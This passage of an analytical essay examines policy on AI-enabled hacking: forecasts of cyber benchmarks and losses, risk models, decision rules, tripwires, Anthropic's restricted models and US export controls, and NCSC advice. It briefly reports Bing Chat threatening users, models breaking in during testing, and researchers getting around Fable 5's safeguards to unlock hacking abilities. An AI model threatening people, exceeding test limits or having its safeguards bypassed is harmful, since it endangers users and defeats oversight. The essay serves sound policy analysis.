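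Human forecasters did far better than extrapolation on RE-Bench and slightly worse on the other two tests, but three tests are too few to show which method is more accurate. Few of the forecasters were security specialists, and it is unclear whether specialists would have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions about AI and other global risks and found that subject experts were about as accurate overall as superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions.

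Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Not extending the trend can explain only a little of the error, because Pimpale and colleagues did extend a trend and their forecast was still much too low. They had warned that it might be too low because it did not account for reasoning models. When tested on past data, their method was typically off by about 10 points, but some of those tests looked only two months ahead.

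AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the organisation's own staff, who ranked highly overall, made particularly accurate forecasts for Cybench. Some of them overestimated progress on the other two benchmarks in the table, so their success on Cybench may reflect a general expectation of fast progress more than insight into hacking.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On Cybench, only 70% of the 130 ranges contained it. This suggests some overconfidence, but all the ranges were for the same result, so one surprising year could explain the shortfall.

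Forecasts of events are harder to judge, because a single outcome is compatible with many probabilities. The survey's median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cyber risk rating from low to medium in 2025, and it did. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people estimated the chance that such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The group's estimate was 15% about five months before the deadline, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and 4% at the end. Nobody publicly reported an attack that met the criteria. The final 4% is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the chance of almost any event that hasn't yet happened falls as its deadline approaches. An attack could also have occurred without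 meeting the criteria, which required investigators to recognise both the use of AI and the state responsible.

The forecasts closest to actual harm are of financial losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts predicted the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. These losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The last row of the table extends that growth.

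| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth of 2022–2025 continues | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

The experts' forecast for 2031 is below the simple trend even if AI progresses rapidly. They may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, but after the missed forecasts on Cybench, this one is worth checking against actual losses. That comparison will provide little evidence about agents that break into networks, because many respondents expected AI-enabled deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to drive the losses, and the FBI's total combines fraud with other cybercrime. Nobody can score even the first forecast until the FBI publishes its figures for 2026.

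### Objections and replies

One objection to risk models is that they give a false sense of precision, since a loss in dollars looks like a measurement even when every input is a guess. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that developers prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds because future risks are so uncertain that risk thresholds are hard to apply reliably. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) replies that vague words are worse. Nobody can refute a prediction that losses will rise "significantly", but if a model predicts a tenfold rise and yearly losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong. Numbers also let experts identify exactly which factor they disagree about.

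The reply works for tenfold changes but not for small ones. Losses reported to the FBI doubled in three years, and nobody has established how much of the increase was due to AI, so those figures could not be used to test a prediction that AI would add 20% to losses. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures to make decisions.

Experts may also lack the relevant experience. The AI systems are too new for anyone to have spent years observing criminals use them, and few people know both AI and security well. SaferAI answers that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data are scarce, and that structured discussion reduces individual biases. It also tested one of its reviewers by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result mildly supports the estimates that assume no AI use, but the test involved only one person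 and did not cover judgements about AI's effect. In the main study, one expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

Correlated errors are the most serious problem, because asking more people does not remove them. The errors of the 345 people who answered the survey's Cybench question did not cancel out, because too many were wrong in the same direction. SaferAI deals with part of the problem by drawing all the factors in each simulated run from the same expert, so that an optimist's estimates stay together. This does not help if all the experts share a mistake, and five characters played by one language model are especially likely to share one. SaferAI's models also leave out some real connections between factors, such as the one between the chance of success and the number of attackers, which should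 rise together.

Other simplifications bias the loss estimates in both directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and include little about how defenders would respond, which raises the estimates. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and probably underestimate rare disasters, which lowers the estimates.

SaferAI therefore recommends using the results mainly for comparisons, such as deciding which kind of attack to prepare for first. An error that inflates every scenario's estimate equally doesn't change their order, but errors that affect some scenarios more than others can still mislead. For example, the simulated experts' narrow ranges helped make ransomware against large firms appear less costly with AI than without it.

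## Whether to act before the theory is settled

Governments and companies already have to decide which models to release or restrict and which defences to pay for, even though forecasts of the losses from AI-enabled hacking can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They also have no settled theory of why models gain hacking skills when they do, how test scores translate into harm, or whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

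Bengio and colleagues write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers still understand little about how models work internally. They also describe an "evaluation gap": pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. In February 2026, they were unsure whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

Some British officials have since taken the pessimistic view. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The evidence so far is mixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel's developers had recently patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that experts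 had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. However, Google counted twice the usual number of exploited zero-days in August, though that is only one month.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that do not work or even do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI systems improve faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about their effects.

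Research on AI hacking can become outdated enough within a few months to mislead a government. RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots was sound, but the chatbots were obsolete by the time the results were published, so a minister who read them that day could not safely have concluded that novices were no threat.

### The case for tying policy to evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a varied group of people who want strong evidence before governments commit themselves. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI, arguing in part that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep the existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue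 in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should have better evidence of a risk the more a policy commits them.

Marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond existing tools, matters because criminals had search engines and hacking tools long before they had AI agents. If a restricted model only helps them do what they could already do, the restriction burdens honest users and prevents no attacks. Supporters of evidence-based policy therefore favor measures that would be useful even if AI turns out to add little risk, such as repairing insecure software, which also stops human attackers.

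In the meantime, most of them want governments to encourage testing before release, make developers disclose more about their safety practices, collect reports of incidents, and protect outside researchers from being sued or banned for testing a model's safeguards. All of these would produce evidence for later decisions.

It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Medical regulators expect randomised trials, while economic policymakers also accept theoretical models. If a government required a randomised trial before every decision about AI hacking, its evidence would always be about an earlier generation of models.

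### The case for acting early

Casper and colleagues object that requiring strong evidence before acting can prevent people from getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the information and can choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and some disasters leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

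They add that industry pays for much AI research and compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns by tobacco and fossil-fuel interests. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

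These parallels show that an industry can misuse calls for evidence, not that everyone who makes such a call is doing so. The evidence about hacking is also biased in more than one direction. AI developers have reasons to hide dangerous abilities, but they also advertise high hacking scores to customers who want strong models, and security companies profit from alarm.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a type of release. Process regulation governs the procedures they must follow, such as registering models, assessing risks or reporting incidents. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

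A February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions covered 15 such measures. The European Union had fully adopted nine. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI. A reporting rule could help outsiders estimate how often models misbehave in testing. After the break-ins during testing in the summer of 2026, they could do this for AISI's test but not for Meta's or Google's.

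Process rules have costs too. Casper and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a registration rule would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. Outside risk assessments cost more. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours on that model's safeguards before its launch. A small developer might be unable to afford that much testing.

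Both camps therefore support rules that generate evidence, but they disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what a company may build or sell.

### A rule for deciding

A decision-maker can often manage without a full theory by comparing costs with expected losses. In the simplest case, a measure is worth taking if

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the harm will occur without the measure, *L* is the loss the measure would then avert, and *C* is its cost. A measure that costs 1 and averts a loss of 50 is worth taking when *p* is above 1/50, or 2%. A government that believes *p* is somewhere between 5% and 40% can act without settling the exact figure, because the measure is worth taking across the whole range. It needs better evidence only if its estimates fall on both sides of 2%.

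*L* includes only the damage that the measure would prevent. If an attack would cause 500 in damage and the measure stops one such attack in ten, *L* is 50. If the measure restricts one model but attackers could do the same damage with another, *L* is close to zero, however dangerous the restricted model is.

This version of the rule compares acting with never acting. The real alternative is often to wait for better evidence and then decide. Suppose that a study will show for certain in six months whether the harm is coming. If it isn't, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, a government that waited has saved *C*. If it is, the government can still act, but a share *w* of the loss has already happened. Acting now is therefore better only if

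*p* × *w* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a tenth of the loss would occur during the wait, *w* × *L* is 5, and the government should act now if *p* is above about 17% and otherwise wait for the study.

This threshold is lower if the measure can be reversed. If the government can drop it as soon as the study's results are reassuring, acting early wastes only what has been spent by then. If that is a tenth of the full cost, the right-hand side falls to a tenth of its value and the threshold returns to about 2%.

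A measure that takes longer to work also has to start sooner. Suppose that losses would begin in six months and continue evenly for ten months, and that replacing old computer systems takes six months. A government that starts today averts all the losses. If it waits six months for the study, the new systems will be ready only after six of the ten months of losses, so *w* is 60% and the threshold is about 3%. If replacement were instant, waiting would add no losses, and the government should wait for the study whatever *p* is.

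| Situation (cost 1, avertable loss 50) | Loss suffered while waiting | Cost already spent if the harm isn't coming | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better evidence is on its way | Not applicable | All | 2% |
| A study is due and the measure is irreversible | 10% | All | 17% |
| A study is due and the measure is reversible | 10% | A tenth | 2% |
| A study is due, but the measure is slow and irreversible | 60% | All | 3% |

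Real studies rarely bring certainty. The less a study is likely to settle, the less it is worth waiting for, and the closer each threshold gets to the one for a government that expects no new evidence. The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing 50 as equivalent to a certain loss of 1, but a hospital that could not survive losing 50 would be right to act at a lower probability.

### Measures that nobody can argue away

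Another drawback of acting early is that rules may accumulate whether or not they help. This follows from the argument that nobody can observe that a system is secure. According to Herley, a newly observed or imagined attack can justify adding a defence, but no observation can justify removing one. AI agents give people many new attacks to imagine, and each could lead to a new rule.

*Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes how this happens inside organisations. Decision-makers readily believe that another control will make them safer. When someone proposes removing one, nobody can disprove the claim that security would suffer. Herley considers the waste most serious when it recurs, as with rules that take up people's time every day. Without testable claims, people also struggle to decide which defences matter most. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed greatly about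 the importance of common advice to users.

Much of the answer is in Herley's own argument. A prediction that something bad will happen is impossible to refute only if it has no deadline. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that cyber incidents in Britain could soon rise more sharply than ever before. Martin gives no figure or end date for this rise. If the NCSC supplied both, people could later check whether the warning was right.

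A government can treat a defensive measure in the same way. It can set an end date for the measure and say beforehand what result would justify renewing it. Suppose that 2% of organisations suffer a serious break-in each year and that a new rule is supposed to halve this. A regulator would need to compare about 2,300 organisations under the rule with 2,300 others for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A national regulator could manage that, ideally by introducing the rule in randomly chosen places first, because organisations that volunteer are probably more careful anyway.

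This doesn't work for rare disasters. If the harm affected only one organisation in 10,000 each year, the regulator would need about 470,000 in each group, and a year without a disaster would prove little. An expiry date still helps, because supporters then have to justify the measure again with current evidence, rather than opponents having to prove it unnecessary.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

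Companies and governments can also agree beforehand on what evidence will make them act. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the usual form of such a promise: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even development until they are.

People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can accept the same commitment to adopt safeguards once it does. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off expect to do little more than testing until then. The commitment also gives evaluators a capability to test for and developers a list of safeguards to prepare.

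The capability that triggers the safeguards is called a tripwire. Tests can miss an ability, and safeguards take time to build, so a developer can leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a model is getting close to a dangerous capability. The buffer's size should depend on the speed of progress. Suppose the danger begins when models can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and testing and new safeguards take a year. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they grow almost sixfold in that year, and the tripwire should be at about 7 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, METR's faster rate for software, it should be at about 4 hours. A sudden jump can still use up the buffer. Claude Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's eight-hour tasks when the trend pointed to well under two hours, so a single release would have crossed either tripwire.

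A capability threshold also leaves out much of what determines harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) notes that a capability assessment is not a full risk assessment. Such an assessment does not cover who can use the model, for example.

A developer could instead set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the estimated risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that this would make it harder for developers to wait until they have seen the estimate before deciding what risk is acceptable. It also acknowledges that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and that a threshold would tempt developers to produce low estimates. It recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. This seems sensible while experts' estimates of the same risk can differ tenfold.

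Another weakness of voluntary commitments is that the company interprets its own promise. In 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it rates both "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk. These releases may be consistent with the old rule if the ratings describe the models without safeguards. But OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and outsiders cannot easily check that judgement.

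### Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. It gave selected defenders access so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the US government also had early access.

The model had found zero-days in well-tested software and written working exploits, which gave Anthropic good evidence of capability. Because criminals did not have the model, Anthropic had no evidence of harm, and its decision depended on a forecast of what they would do with it.

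Anthropic lost sales because of the restriction, though the publicity may have made up for some of them. Organisations outside the programme had to search their software with other tools. Anthropic could end both problems at any time by widening access, but nobody could undo a successful attack. In such a case, the decision rule favours restricting first, even if the probability of harm is fairly low.

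Critics such as Yann LeCun and Daniel Stenberg thought Mythos Preview was overhyped. If cheaper models could find the same flaws, attackers could use those instead, and restricting Mythos Preview prevented little harm. This criticism is much weaker for exploits, because Mythos Preview wrote them far better than other models of the time. Bruce Schneier objected that the public had to take Anthropic's word for most of the findings.

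The head start lasted only about five months after the announcement, when an open-weight model appeared that could build complete exploits by itself. By then Mozilla had fixed the flaws found in Firefox, but other open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of those reported to them. The restriction was therefore most useful to organisations with enough staff to fix their own code. Funding for volunteer maintainers might have helped more than a longer restriction.

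Nobody knows how many attacks it prevented, because that depends on what criminals would have done with the model in those months.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

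The order followed a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites press reports that the method gave access to unrestricted abilities, such as finding zero-days and writing exploits. Anthropic, however, said that the demonstration it reviewed had identified only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

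Outsiders could not settle the matter, because the government published neither the order nor its evidence. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's research and said it showed abilities that defenders need. Her assessment supports Anthropic's account, although Anthropic had shown her the findings.

If Anthropic was right, the order prevented almost nothing, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. The government may have feared that the same method would unlock much more than the researchers had demonstrated. If so, it would have been reasonable to pause briefly while specialists checked, since a pause is reversible and the check might have taken only days. That fear is a weaker reason for an order with no published end date or condition for lifting it.

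Users immediately lost access, for nearly three weeks, to a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some of them used it to defend their systems. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to control such access.

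Other critics objected to how the government had acted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* called the order's breadth unprecedented and asked why it applied to only one company. Some observers suspected the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

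Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might respond to the order by keeping more models in-house and telling the government less about possible weaknesses. If so, the order would have made later decisions harder, because governments depend on developers for much of their evidence. In Casper and colleagues' distinction between process rules and substantive restrictions, the order was a substantive restriction, and it may have discouraged companies from sharing information. A process rule, such as a duty to report bypasses, would have given the government more information.

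On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, which suggests a narrower order had been possible from the start. On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with the company, according to Bove (2026).

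9to5Google reports that CAISI's researchers described the new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong", so the government could claim some success. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* says the stricter filter may also block harmless requests. The filter was adopted because of the controls and remained after they ended, much as Herley would predict. To test whether it is worth keeping, Anthropic could publish how many harmless requests it blocks and how many attacks it stops that the old filter would have missed.

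### The NCSC's call for basic defences

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their cyber risk after two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Its announcement, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says AI's progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice. Organisations should first disconnect anything that does not need to be online, and patch the rest within hours instead of days. They should replace or remove old internet-facing systems that they cannot patch or monitor, and assume in the meantime that intruders may already be inside them. They should also use stronger logins, keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack.

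The NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise the networks of some British companies, especially those that fall short of official security standards, though defenders could probably detect such attacks. It expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027.

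The test supports the advice to limit what an intruder can do once inside a network, because the agents succeeded after starting inside Zero Energy's. It provides little evidence about how easily an agent could get in from the internet, which is the NCSC's first priority. Better evidence for that priority comes from real attacks, such as those with ARTEX and exploit_agent, in which agents exploited familiar weaknesses and newly patched flaws.

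The advice holds whether or not AI favours attackers. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their basic goals. Removing an exposed server protects a company from people as well as from agents. Suppose the work costs a small firm $2,000 and a break-in would cost it $100,000. The work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than two percentage points, whoever the attacker is. Replacing old systems can also take many months, so organisations that wait for a wave of attacks may finish too late.

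Patching within hours is the most demanding part, since many owners have taken months and some have to interrupt their work to install an update. A faulty patch can also stop a working system. An organisation that cannot patch every machine that quickly could do so only for the few that anyone on the internet can reach.

Herley's objection also applies to the NCSC, since most of its advice is familiar and it has not said what would lead it to withdraw any of it. But the NCSC did rank its recommendations by priority, which helps organisations that can't afford them all.

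The announcement is only days old, so nobody can yet tell how many organisations will follow it or whether it will prevent break-ins. The NCSC could check its advice on removing old systems a year after the open-weight models in the forecast become available. If organisations that kept those systems online have suffered no more break-ins than similar organisations that removed them, it should reconsider that advice.
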